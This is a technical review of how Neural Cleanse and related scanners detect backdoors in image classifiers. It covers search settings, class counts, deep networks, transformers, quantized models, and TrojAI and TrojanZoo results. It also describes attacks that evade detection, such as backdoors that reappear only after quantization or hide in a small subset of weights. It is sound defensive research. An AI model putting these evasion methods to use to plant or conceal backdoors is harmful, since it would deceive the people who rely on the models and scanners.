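| 10 | Success rate at or above 99% for ten steps | 0.001 |
| 19 | Still at or above 99% | 0.0015 |
| 29 | Still at or above 99% | 0.00225 |
| 39 | Below 99% for ten steps | 0.00122 |
| 49 | At or above 99% for ten steps | 0.00184 |

(The first raise comes after nine steps because step 10 already counts towards it.)

λ never settles but goes on rising and falling. This does little harm, because the code keeps the smallest successful mask it has found. A user who switches on the option to keep the last mask instead will get a norm that depends on where in the cycle the search ended.

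A success rate that crosses 99% every few steps causes more trouble. Neither count reaches ten, so λ does not change and may remain far below the value needed to shrink the mask. If this happens from the start, λ stays at zero for the whole search, and the search never penalizes mask size. The log then shows a constant λ and a success rate that hovers around the threshold.

Early stopping can also end a search too soon. The code stops once λ has both risen and fallen and the best norm has gone 20 steps without a single-step drop of more than 1%. Suppose that in the example the last such drop came at step 29, and the success rate stayed below 99% even after the cut at step 39. The search would end at step 49, just before a second cut in λ. The user would get a working patch, but it would be no smaller than the best patch at step 29.

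This would happen more easily with the factor of 1.22 from the comment, because the cut at step 39 would lower λ only to 0.00184. That is still above 0.0015, the last value at which the patch worked.

The rule can also stop a search that is still making slow progress, because it compares each step only with the step before. A mask that shrinks by 0.9% per step loses about 17% of its norm in 20 steps, but no single step counts as an improvement. At that rate, a target class whose mask has a norm of 50 would need another 133 steps to reach 15. If many searches end early, switching early stopping off for a few classes will show whether their norms keep falling.

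### Initial mask weight, steps, learning rate and starting point

No study seems to have measured how Neural Cleanse's detection rate changes when the initial λ, the learning rate or the number of steps is varied alone. Most of the effects below are therefore deduced from the code, and their size in practice is unknown.

An initial λ that is 100 times too high makes the patch fail as soon as the penalty begins, and it takes eight cuts, or about 80 steps, to bring λ back into range. If the search runs out of steps first, the code returns a mask from before the penalty began, which may cover much of the image. In the log, the current norm is tiny and the success rate is low, but the best norm stays at a large early value.

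If the initial λ is 100 times too low, the search may end before λ is high enough. The schedule allows at most nine raises in the first 100 steps, which multiply λ by only 38. The user would see a success rate near 100%, with λ still rising and the norm still falling when the search ends. The same pattern can appear if the initial λ was reasonable but the search had too few steps.

An initial λ that suits small images may be too high for large ones. An opaque patch over 1% of the picture has a norm of about 10 on a 32×32 image and about 500 on a 224×224 image. At the same λ, the size penalty is therefore 49 times as large, but there is no reason to expect the cross-entropy to grow with the number of pixels. The initial λ will probably need to be lower for ImageNet-sized photographs than for small traffic-sign images.

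The closest thing to a measurement of how many steps are needed comes from Wang and colleagues, who tracked class rankings during the scan of their backdoored YouTube Face model. The target class's rank settled after roughly 12 iterations. After the first 10, about 80 of the 100 classes with the smallest norms remained in that group from one iteration to the next. Wang and colleagues therefore ended the shortened scan once more than 50 of the 100 had remained for 10 iterations in a row.

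A short search was therefore enough to find the suspicious classes in that model. This does not show that a short search gives usable norms, because even the shortened scan finished the optimization for 200 classes.

The learning rate sets how far the mask moves at each update. If it is too low, the norm falls slowly, and the search may run out of steps or trigger early stopping. If it is too high, the patch can overshoot repeatedly, so the success rate moves back and forth across the threshold and λ doesn't change. Scans of the same model with different seeds would then give noticeably different norms.

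A high learning rate also makes the recorded success rate less reliable. The code updates the mask after each minibatch and saves the mask it has at the end of the step, but it records the average success rate over all the minibatches in that step. The saved mask may therefore have a lower success rate than the one recorded. A user can check this by stamping the final patch on a separate set of clean images and measuring its success rate.

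The starting mask and pattern can determine which patch the search finds. The clearest measured example is the ABS experiment, in which the search found either the planted rectangle or a wing, depending on the random start. In Wang's code, masks that start close to fully transparent or fully opaque also change slowly, because the code optimizes the mask through a tanh function, which makes the gradient about 25 times smaller at a mask value of 0.99 than at 0.5. Adam partly offsets this by rescaling gradients, but starting in the middle of the range is safer.

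### The 99% threshold and the configuration warning

Wang and colleagues write in a footnote that detection was "not sensitive" to the 99% success threshold in their experiments. But they warn users of their public code that they have seen several cases where an incorrect configuration led to poor detection and repair.

A lower attack-success threshold makes the task easier for every class, so all the mask norms fall. If they fall by similar proportions, the anomaly index hardly changes. The threshold is separate from the configuration, which includes the image size, preprocessing method, number of classes, learning rate, number of steps and initial λ. A preprocessing mistake can make the search optimize images in a format the model wasn't trained on, and changing the threshold won't correct that.

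Wang and colleagues also say that most of their optimization parameters worked for all the models they tested, so they expect the same configuration to work elsewhere. It is a reasonable starting point, but they tested only a few models, all with patch triggers, and the warning comes from other users' experience.

The early-stop threshold is also 0.99, but it refers to the change in the norm, not the share of images that the patch moves. Anyone who reports "threshold 0.99" should say which one they mean.

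### How many clean images the search needs

With fewer clean images, a patch has to work on fewer inputs, so the smallest patch that meets the threshold is no larger and usually smaller. That patch may then fail on new images. The backdoor's target class already has a shortcut that works on nearly every image, so its mask norm can fall only slightly. The norms of classes without a backdoor may fall further, which would narrow the gap that detection depends on.

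A small set also makes the threshold effectively stricter. With 20 images, a patch that moves 19 of them to the target class has a success rate of only 95%, so one mislabelled or hard-to-flip image can keep λ at zero. This can matter in practice. *Better Trigger Inversion* (Tao, 2022) notes that the TrojAI organizers supplied between 2 and 50 clean images per class, depending on the round.

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) repaired models with Neural Cleanse using 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the training set as clean data (500 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10), then measured how often the attacker's trigger still worked. All the models were ResNet-18s, and repair was allowed to lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch are attacks that give the target label to only some of the images that carry the trigger.

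| Dataset | Attack | Success before repair | After, with 1% | After, with 2.5% | After, with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 100% | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 100% | 53% | 21% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 94% | 72% | 84% | 79% |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 97% | 83% | 77% | 62% |
| ImageNet | Adap-Patch | 75% | 29% | 33% | 15% |
| ImageNet | Adap-Blend | 56% | 37% | 50% | 46% |

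More data clearly helped against Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, but made little difference against BadNets on the same dataset and did not help against Adap-Blend. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The experiment also did not measure detection, and its results combine the effect of more data on the trigger search with its effect on the fine-tuning that followed. Half of each test set was enough for Wang and colleagues, but most users will have far less data.

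Lukas and Kerschbaum's method for choosing settings is worth copying. They assumed that the defender has a few trusted images and can plant a BadNets backdoor in their own model. Because the defender knows the trigger, they can try a grid of settings and see which ones work. Lukas and Kerschbaum ran a separate grid for each dataset, architecture and number of trusted images, then kept the settings fixed for every attack.

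They picked the settings that gave the best repair, but a user who wants to detect backdoors should rank settings by detection instead. This requires clean models as well as backdoored ones, since settings that flag every model would otherwise look perfect. Settings chosen on BadNets may also work better for small patches than for other triggers.

### Local minima and patches that work for innocent classes

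Even with a carefully chosen learning rate and λ, the search may get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the mask or pattern improves the result although a much better patch exists. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao (2022) plotted a loss surface with several local minima and argued that they keep Neural Cleanse from reaching the optimum.

Tao also compared methods on one normally trained classifier, trying to make it mistake pictures of loggerhead turtles for another class. Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28% of the validation images after 9 minutes. Tao's method changed 822 pixels and succeeded on 70% after 4 minutes. A scanner would have little chance of flagging a backdoored class if the patch it found for that class were 33 times larger than necessary.

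But this model was clean, so the example also shows that a better optimizer can find small, effective patches where nobody has planted a backdoor. Shrinking the patches of non-target classes makes detection harder unless the target class's patch shrinks too, so better optimization does not necessarily make clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart.

Lukas and Kerschbaum describe both problems. In their experiments, Neural Cleanse often settled on a generic pattern that hardly resembled the planted trigger, because many unrelated patterns also satisfied the objective. It could find a trigger with a high success rate for any class, even one that nobody had attacked. On CIFAR-10, one such trigger looked like an airplane and made the model predict "airplane". They connect these triggers with universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that make a model misclassify most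 images even if it has no backdoor.

Xu and colleagues stamped the trigger on 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images, and their Neural Cleanse runs caught every BadNets model with that dataset and architecture. Lukas and Kerschbaum used the same dataset and architecture but stamped the trigger on only 50 images for the BadNets model in their comparison of attacks. The two groups also used different code and search settings. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the reason for the different results is still unclear.

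To tell a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness, Lukas and Kerschbaum propose calibrated inversion. It works in three steps:

1. Make a repaired copy of the suspect model by fine-tuning it on trusted images. The tuning keeps the weights close to the original ones but pushes the internal representations of images away from those of the original model.
2. For each class, search for a trigger that makes the original model predict that class while the repaired copy still predicts the correct label.
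3. Score the class by comparing how the trigger affects the two models, and use the highest class score for the verdict.

Both models should share most of their ordinary weaknesses, so an airplane-shaped patch should fool both and fail the second requirement, while a planted trigger should fool only the original. The method's loss has no mask norm, so there is no λ to set. The method also avoids a problem with triggers such as reflections, which look faint but have such a large norm that Neural Cleanse may not flag them even after recovering them.

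The published pseudocode for the score needs checking before anyone reimplements it. It takes the trigger's success rate on the original model and subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy on the correct labels. A perfect planted trigger would have 100% for both, so its score would be zero. Lukas and Kerschbaum probably meant to subtract the trigger's success rate on the repaired copy, which would give such a trigger a high score.

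They report that calibrated inversion separated clean from backdoored models better than Neural Cleanse for both versions of BadNets they tested, at every number of poisoned images. Here are its AUCs for six attacks, each next to the attack's success rate. Refool uses reflections as triggers, and the adversarial attack uses a pattern computed to mislead a network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: AUC | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: AUC |
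|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.76 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Adap-Blend | 94% | 0.65 | 56% | 0.95 |
| Adap-Patch | 100% | 0.73 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 98% | 0.68 | 46% | 0.55 |
| Refool | 38% | 0.70 | 74% | 1.00 |
| WaNet | 29% | 0.65 | 20% | 0.63 |

The CIFAR-10 results are modest. The ImageNet results look much better, but the main ImageNet tests used only three poisoned models per setting because of the cost of training, so even a perfect AUC is weak evidence.

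The number of poisoned images mattered too. With 5 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the BadNets trigger worked 69% of the time and the AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 20, the trigger worked 99% of the time and the AUC rose to 0.80. A detection rate for "BadNets on CIFAR-10" is therefore hard to interpret without the poisoning ratio.

Calibrated inversion also depends on a successful repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed an attack in which someone who controls the whole training process hides the backdoor in a small, random subset of the weights. After their repair, the attack's success rate was still at least 75%, and the AUC for detecting it was at most 0.66.

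### Parameter tests in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme ran competitions in which teams submitted detectors for backdoored models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), has a section on how detectors respond to changes in their parameters. This study is much more systematic than any published for Neural Cleanse, but it does not vary the parameters of a trigger search.

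The main experiment covered two backdoor detectors for models that locate objects in images. ICSI-2 comes from a team whose method the report describes under weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, judging by its parameter names, measures how a model's output responds to small changes in the input. Both pass their measurements to a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees into one score.

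Reese and colleagues varied one parameter at a time, drawing 128 values from the range the team had suggested and leaving the other parameters at their recommended values. For each value, they retrained the detector and ran it on 119 models (59 clean and 60 backdoored), which gave 15,232 verdicts per parameter. A verdict was wrong if the score fell on the wrong side of 0.5.

| Detector | Parameter varied | Wrong verdicts | Share |
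|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | Maximum number of features | 3,135 | 20.6% |
| ICSI-2 | Learning rate | 1,559 | 10.2% |
| ICSI-2 | Number of trees | 920 | 6.0% |
| ICSI-2 | Maximum tree depth | 818 | 5.4% |
| ICSI-2 | Minimum samples to split a branch | 212 | 1.4% |
| ICSI-2 | Minimum samples in a leaf | 158 | 1.0% |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Learning rate | 1,382 | 9.1% |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Maximum tree depth | 1,139 | 7.5% |
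| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Number of trees | 1,077 | 7.1% |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Noise added to the input | 1,024 | 6.7% |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Number of noisy samples | 1,024 | 6.7% |

Both detectors had an AUC of about 0.99 with the settings their teams had submitted. Yet when ICSI-2's maximum number of features varied within its suggested range, a fifth of the verdicts were wrong. A high competition score is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform after someone retrains it with other settings. The shares of wrong verdicts depend on how wide a range each team suggested, so they are better for comparing parameters within a detector than for comparing the two detectors.

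Both figures of 1,024 equal 8 times 128. The simplest explanation is that neither parameter changed any verdict, so the detector got the same eight models wrong at every value.

For the two minimum-sample parameters of ICSI-2, the values that led to wrong verdicts were in a separate part of the range, so a user could avoid them. For the other parameters, the values that led to right and wrong verdicts overlapped. A second analysis with decision trees also ranked the learning rate and the maximum number of features as the most influential parameters of ICSI-2, and the learning rate as the most influential for Perspecta-PurdueRutgers.

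This learning rate controls how much each new tree contributes to the classifier. It is unrelated to the learning rate used to update the mask in Neural Cleanse, so the results don't show which value to use there. But the experimental design would be easy to reuse. A user could vary the initial λ or the number of steps within a plausible range, rerun the search on the same models, and count how many verdicts change.

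Before this experiment, Reese and colleagues had tried two standard methods of sensitivity analysis, Sobol and FAST, which divide the variation in a score among the parameters that cause it. Sobol needed more samples than they could collect. FAST gave stable sensitivities of about 0.98 to 0.99 for some models when they varied ICSI-2's only inference parameter, which applies when the trained detector scans a model. These values are not very informative, because a parameter that varies alone must account for all the variation in the score, whether the score moves a little or a lot.

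A simpler and more useful comparison was a plot for Perspecta, a detector for classifiers of PDF files. It showed how much each model's score changed as the inference parameter varied. The models with the worst scores also tended to be those whose scores changed most. If the same is true of Neural Cleanse, a user could treat the result as inconclusive when a model's anomaly index changes a lot between settings, but nobody seems to have tested this.

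In the same part of the report, Reese and colleagues used software that searches for causal links to relate detector scores to how the backdoored models were made. In an image round and a text round, they found a possible link with adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. The effect in the image round looked small, and they found it hard to explain. Models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one.

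They also found that teams adjusted the scores their detectors reported. Early rounds ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so avoiding extreme scores could improve a team's ranking. In round 12, a detector that gave only the scores 0 and 0.92 had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. Another submission with more varied scores had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but the highest AUC, 0.992. Anyone who tunes a scanner against a single metric can worsen another without noticing, so it is safer to record the AUC together with the detection rate and false positive rate at the threshold that will be used.

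## Checking that the dataset and architecture suit the scanner

Careful tuning cannot make a scan work if the model has too few classes or its file format blocks the gradients that the search needs. It is less clear whether scans work on deep networks and transformers, because the studies that report failures on them tested only one backdoored model of each kind per dataset.

### Two classes, three classes and many

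Neural Cleanse cannot flag a model that has only two classes, because its outlier test gives both classes the same index. If the norms are 15 and 70, for example, the median is 42.5 and both norms lie 27.5 away from it, so the median distance is also 27.5. Each class therefore has an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and any other pair of unequal norms gives the same result. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved this algebraically in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. The search may still recover the trigger, but to judge a two-class model, a user would have to compare its smaller norm with the norms from clean models trained for the same task.

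With three classes, the verdict depends heavily on the two classes without a backdoor. If the target class has a norm of 15 and the others have norms of 65 and 75, the target's index is 3.37. If the others have norms of 60 and 80 instead, the target's index falls to 1.52.

The usual threshold can cause false alarms when there are many classes. Wang and colleagues attach a 95% probability to an index above 2, but that probability applies to a single class. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which is the side that the scanner checks. If the norms of a clean model with N classes were normal and independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.97725^N. The table compares this prediction with the clean models in the original test.

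| Clean model | Classes | Predicted chance of a false alarm | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 21% | No |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | No |
| PubFig | 65 | 78% | No |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | Almost 100% | No |
| Base model for the two Trojan Attack models | 2,622 | Almost 100% | No |

The last two rows make it very unlikely that the norms are normally distributed. Their skew is a likely reason, since it leaves less room for unusually small values. In the extreme case of an exponential distribution, even a norm of zero would have an index of only 0.97, so the scanner could never flag anything.

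The formula also assumes that the median and the spread are known, but the scanner estimates them from the same few norms. For three classes with normally distributed norms, the formula gives a 7% chance of a false alarm, while an exact calculation gives 23%.

A threshold of 2 therefore has no fixed false positive rate. It is safer to scan several clean models with the same dataset and architecture and see how high their indices go than to raise the threshold according to the normal formula. To keep the predicted rate at 5%, the formula requires a threshold of 2.57 for 10 classes, 3.04 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. The last would miss the backdoored YouTube Face model, whose index was 3.91.

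The saved norms also show whether a scan could have flagged any class. Norms can't be negative, so the index of a small-norm class can't exceed the median divided by the divisor (1.4826 times the median absolute deviation). In the earlier example of a poor search, the median was 69 and the divisor 39.3, which gives a limit of 1.76, so even a target class with a norm of zero would have passed as clean. The limit exceeds 2 only if the median absolute deviation is less than about 34% of the median.

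### Deeper networks

Qiu and colleagues also reported that Neural Cleanse almost always fails on deeper, more complicated networks. For each of four architectures, they trained one clean and one backdoored model on CIFAR-10 and another such pair on the German traffic signs, making 16 models in all. The trigger, a white square for CIFAR-10 and a white triangle for the traffic signs, covered 3.5% of the picture, well below the size at which the original traffic-sign tests began to fail. Every backdoor worked on more than 99% of stamped images.

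| Architecture | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10: clean / backdoored | GTSRB: clean / backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | Not flagged / flagged | Flagged / flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | Not flagged / not flagged | Flagged / flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | Not flagged / not flagged | Not flagged / not flagged |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | Not flagged / not flagged | Not flagged / not flagged |

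The scanner classified both the backdoored and the clean model correctly only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Overall it flagged 3 of 8 backdoored models (exact 95% confidence interval 9% to 76%) and 2 of 8 clean ones (3% to 65%). At one point Qiu and colleagues describe backdoored models with deeper networks as "always regarded as benign", but their ResNet101 result on traffic signs contradicts this. Both false alarms came from the 43-class dataset, which fits the idea that more classes produce more false alarms, but four clean models per dataset are too few to confirm it.

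They suggest that deep networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to recover. In their pictures, the patches recovered from the deeper models look more like objects of the target class and less like the planted trigger.

However, the experiment does not isolate depth, because the architectures also differ in design. The number of parameters is an unlikely cause, since ResNeXt152 has the fewest. Nor is it depth alone that makes the scanner fail, since in the BAN tests Neural Cleanse detected 90% of the BadNets models with both the 121-layer DenseNet121 and the much shallower VGG16.

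*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), which has several authors in common with the study of deeper networks, provides another comparison. Its trigger was a 6×6 white square, and these are the indices of the backdoored models at full precision:

| Dataset | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.6 | 0.87 | 20.7 |
| GTSRB | 3.23 | 3.21 | 1.24 |

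On traffic signs, the scanner missed only the deepest network. On handwritten digits, it missed ResNet18, while the deeper ResNet50 had by far the highest anomaly index. But that index is hard to trust, because the scan flagged three clean classes along with the target. After further training removed the backdoor from this ResNet50, its index rose to 56.9 and the scan flagged two clean classes.

An index of 56.9 requires a divisor below 2% of the median norm, which means at least half of the norms were almost identical. When norms are this close together, an ordinary difference between classes can produce a huge index. Anyone who gets a very high index should therefore check the individual norms before treating the index as strong evidence.

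Unsuitable search settings could also explain the failures on deeper networks. Qiu and colleagues used the original public code, and a learning rate or number of steps that works for VGG19 may leave the search unfinished on ResNeXt152. An experimenter who knows the trigger can test this by rerunning the search from the planted trigger. If the second search finds a much smaller patch, the first search missed the shortcut. If the two patches have similar norms, the trigger offers no advantage over the first patch, and a longer search is less likely to help.

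### Transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them. In *We must protect the Transformers*, Raj, Roy and colleagues rewrote Neural Cleanse in PyTorch and tested it on two convolutional networks, two transformers that rely on self-attention alone (ViT and DeiT) and two hybrids. They trained each model on clean data and then fine-tuned it on poisoned images.

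| Model | Type | Index on GTSRB | Index on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-layer CNN | Convolutional | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| ConViT | Hybrid | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Compact Transformer | Hybrid | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| DeiT | Self-attention | Wrong class | 1.31 |
| ViT | Self-attention | Wrong class | 1.71 |

The scanner identified the backdoor in all eight convolutional and hybrid models and in none of the four pure transformers. However, each index comes from a single model, and five of the eight detected models scored below 2.5. Raj and colleagues also report no indices for clean models, so we cannot tell whether a threshold of 1.5, which would catch the CIFAR-10 ViT, would also flag clean transformers.

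On traffic signs, the scanner ranked the wrong class first by a small margin. For ViT, the two norms are 0.81 and 0.819, about 1% apart. Another random starting point could easily reverse a difference this small, so repeating the search with several seeds would be a sensible first check.

Raj and colleagues looked for the cause inside the networks by comparing the 1,000 neurons that the planted trigger activated most strongly with the 1,000 that the recovered trigger activated most strongly. By the end of the search, the overlap was 61% for the 6-layer CNN and 42% for ResNet-18, but only 19% to 24% for the other four architectures. Low overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because the scanner detected the backdoors in the hybrids, where overlap was as low as in the pure transformers.

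The speed of the search may matter more. On the 6-layer CNN, the target class already had a clearly smaller norm than the others a third of the way through the search. The search took longer on ConViT and longer still on ViT and DeiT, where several classes ended with low norms, some lower than the target's. An unfinished search could produce this result, so anyone scanning a transformer should check whether the norms are still falling when the search stops.

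Raj and colleagues prefer another explanation, that cutting a picture into patches hides a trigger from a search that works on single pixels. Their direct evidence is one comparison, in which the trigger recovered from a CNN was closer to the original (a distance of 0.014) than the one from ViT (0.023). One could test the idea by training some models with a trigger inside a single patch and others with the same trigger across a patch boundary. If the explanation is right, the scanner should find the trigger more easily in the first group.

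Detecting a backdoor also did not guarantee recovering a usable trigger. The Compact Transformer was flagged on traffic signs with an index of 2.45, but its accuracy was only 74% after unlearning with the recovered trigger, compared with 95% after unlearning with the original trigger. For ResNet-18, accuracy was about 94% with either trigger.

### Model capacity in the TrojAI report

Reese and colleagues discuss model capacity and backdoor detection in a section of the TrojAI report. The first part of the section uses toy networks, with at most six hidden layers of a few nodes each, that separate blue from orange dots on a plane. The experimenters hypothesized that a network with a backdoor would use more of its capacity than a clean one.

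To measure this, they recorded which nodes in a layer had a positive output for each dot. A layer with eight nodes has 2⁸ = 256 possible on-off combinations, or states. For each class, they then calculated

inefficiency = Σ q·log₂ q − log₂(m/n),

where q is the share of the class's dots that produce a given state, m is the number of classes and n is the number of possible states. With two classes and 256 states, the result is 7 if all the dots of a class produce the same state. It is 0 if they are spread evenly over 128 states, which is the class's fair share of the layer.

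The main comparison used networks with six layers of eight nodes. When the backdoor made the network classify some blue dots as orange, the inefficiency for the blue class was, in every layer, at least 0.454 lower than in the clean network. But retraining a network from new random starting values changed the measure by about 0.46 (an average standard deviation), so the smallest of these differences could be chance. On a harder dataset of two spirals, the smallest differences were about 0.03, less than the 0.1 that could result from regenerating the data.

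These simulations compare individual pairs of networks and do not give a detection rate for small or large models. The measure also needs a clean network trained on the same task for comparison, which someone checking a downloaded model rarely has.

The second part of the section applies the measure to the traffic-sign classifiers from the early TrojAI rounds. In one ResNet101 layer, 2,500 images of a single class produced about 5.4 million of the 2⁶⁴ possible states, or roughly 3 in 10 trillion. A network with so much spare capacity could probably store a backdoor while barely visibly changing how much of the layer it uses.

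That would affect detectors that look for traces in the weights more than it would affect trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex models, while trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach as models grew. This does not show that the original scanner works on ResNet101, because the later rounds used newer inversion methods and included tasks other than image classification. But it makes model size alone an unlikely reason for the scanner's failures there.

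### Image resolution and similar classes

The original tests offer some indirect evidence on resolution. Wang and colleagues detected the backdoors in the PubFig model and both Trojan Attack models, all of which used pictures of about the same size. The PubFig trigger had 576 pixels and covered about 1% of the picture, which implies roughly 50,000 pixels per picture, compared with 1,024 for the traffic signs.

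Detection is therefore still possible at high resolution, but the search is larger. A 224×224 picture has 50,176 mask values and 150,528 colour values to optimize, 49 times as many as a 32×32 picture. In Tao's turtle experiment, such a search ended far from the smallest patch.

Suppose a network with 224×224 inputs is fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged from 32×32, so a 3×3 trigger covers 21×21 pixels. If the scanner searches on the enlarged picture, it can use details too fine for any 32×32 picture to contain, and may therefore find small patches for classes that have no backdoor. The search avoids this if it optimizes the patch at 32×32 and enlarges each stamped picture before passing it to the network.

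Similarity between two classes should matter less in the standard search than in the search over pairs of classes. The standard search needs one patch that works on images from every class, and a patch that makes the model classify a 60 km/h sign as an 80 km/h sign won't necessarily work on a stop sign. In the search over pairs, every similar pair could produce a small patch.

A class is more likely to have a low norm in a clean model if one small feature is enough to identify it, as the wing was for "airplane" in the ABS experiment. Reese and colleagues describe related shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Visual similarity does not always predict which classes are easy to reach. In ConViT, Raj and colleagues found that a class that did not look like the target also had a very small norm, though the target's was still smaller.

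Clean models trained on the same data can show which classes have small trigger norms even without a backdoor. If the class with the smallest norm in a suspect model also has the smallest norm in most clean models, its low rank is weak evidence of a backdoor. A norm far below the clean models' norms for the same class would be stronger evidence.

### Quantized models

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Full precision (FP32) uses 32 bits per weight, INT8 uses 8 bits, which allow 256 values, and INT4 uses 4 bits, which allow 16. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences on two backdoored ResNet-18 models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs. They planted both backdoors by adding a 3×3 white square to 10% of the training images. The table gives the results for Neural Cleanse.

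| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FP32 | 90.8% | 99.8% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | INT8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | INT4 | 52.7% | 91.0% | No |
| GTSRB | FP32 | 96.0% | 99.4% | Yes |
| GTSRB | INT8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | No |
| GTSRB | INT4 | 95.6% | 99.3% | Yes |

Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors at full precision but neither at INT8. The other four defences missed both even at full precision, so only Neural Cleanse got worse, although Pandey and Ye conclude that INT8 reduces the detection rate of all five defences to zero. They tested no clean models, so they could not measure false positive rates.

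The norms suggest that those two detections disappeared because the search lost its gradients. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, the target class had a norm of 215.6 and the median was 282.1, but at INT8 every class had a norm of exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye blame flat regions and jumps in the quantized model's loss, but a rough loss surface would more likely leave a different norm for each class.

Identical norms would be expected if the classification loss no longer affected the search, because only the size penalty would then change the mask. The penalty is the same for every class, so searches that start from the same mask would all end at the same norm. The outlier test would also fail, because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which would be zero.

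The software makes this likely. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts fully connected and recurrent layers but not convolutions. In a ResNet-18, it would have changed only the final layer, which would explain why accuracy and attack success stayed the same to the first decimal place. The converted layers are designed for inference and normally do not pass gradients back to the input.

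The INT4 results also point to lost gradients. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights to 16 levels and then converted them back to FP32, so the search still had gradients, and Neural Cleanse detected the traffic-sign backdoor. If coarse weights hid the backdoor, INT4's 16 levels should have hidden it at least as well as INT8's 256.

The INT4 failure on CIFAR-10 probably has a different cause. Rounding damaged that model so badly that it misclassified almost half of the clean images. The search was also far from the smallest patch even at full precision. It recovered a patch with a mask norm of 215.6, while the planted square has a norm of 9, or 27 counting each colour channel separately.

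Before a scan, a user can check for lost gradients by computing the gradient of the classification loss, without the size penalty, with respect to a few input images. If the software returns no gradient, or zeros for every image, the scan's result will be meaningless.

Neural Cleanse can work on INT8 models. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* reports anomaly indices above 2 for four of nine backdoored INT8 models: two of three VGG16s, two of three ResNet18s and none of the three ResNet50s. (The accompanying text also lists four detections, but some of the models it names are different.) The experimenters had built an emulator that does INT8 arithmetic using FP32 numbers, which may have given the trigger search usable gradients.

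Pandey and Ye recommend scanning a model before quantizing it, which is sensible for an ordinary backdoor, but the nine INT8 models came from an attack designed to defeat this check. The attacker first plants a backdoor at full precision, then trains the model to ignore the trigger while keeping every weight close enough to its old value to round to the same integer. The full-precision model behaves normally, and the backdoor returns when the user quantizes it. Before quantization, the trigger worked on at most about 1% of images, and eight of the nine models had an index below 2.

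A user who plans to deploy a quantized model should therefore scan both the original and a copy with its weights rounded to the deployed precision and then converted back to FP32. The copy keeps the rounded weights that bring the backdoor back, and the search can still compute gradients through it.

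## What TrojanZoo measured

Most of the results so far came from different code, models and settings, so a low score could reflect either the attack or the setup. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reduced this problem by running eight attacks and five model scanners, including Neural Cleanse, in one PyTorch code base. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's average score was above the alarm threshold for six of the eight attacks. But the paper reports averages instead of detection rates and gives no scores for clean models, so readers can't work out how often the scanner is right.

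### One code base and ten models per attack

Pang and colleagues made ten backdoored models for each attack and setting. Their main results are for CIFAR-10, and the clean accuracy in those results (95.4%) matches that of their ResNet18. The planted triggers covered 3×3 pixels. The BadNets attack poisoned 1% of the training data, compared with 5% in the BAN tests and 10% to 20% in the original evaluation. Its trigger still worked on 93.3% of images, and the triggers of the other seven attacks worked on 95% to 100%.

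For each backdoored model, TrojanZoo recorded the anomaly index of the true target class, then averaged it over the models. A user who scans an unknown model doesn't know the target class and can only look at the highest index. The scanner would still flag a model whose target class scored 1.8 if another class scored 2.3.

| Attack | How it differs from BadNets | Neural Cleanse index (± standard deviation) |
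|---|---|---|
| BadNets | – | 3.08 ± 0.65 |
| TrojanNN (the Trojan Attack of the 2019 tests) | Chooses the trigger's colours to activate neurons that clean images rarely activate | 2.69 ± 0.47 |
| Adversarial backdoor embedding (ABE) | Trains the model so that a second network cannot tell the internal features of triggered and clean images apart | 2.67 ± 0.51 |
| Reflection | Uses a trigger that looks like the reflection of another picture | 2.48 ± 0.51 |
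| Targeted | Puts the trigger in random positions during training | 2.44 ± 0.38 |
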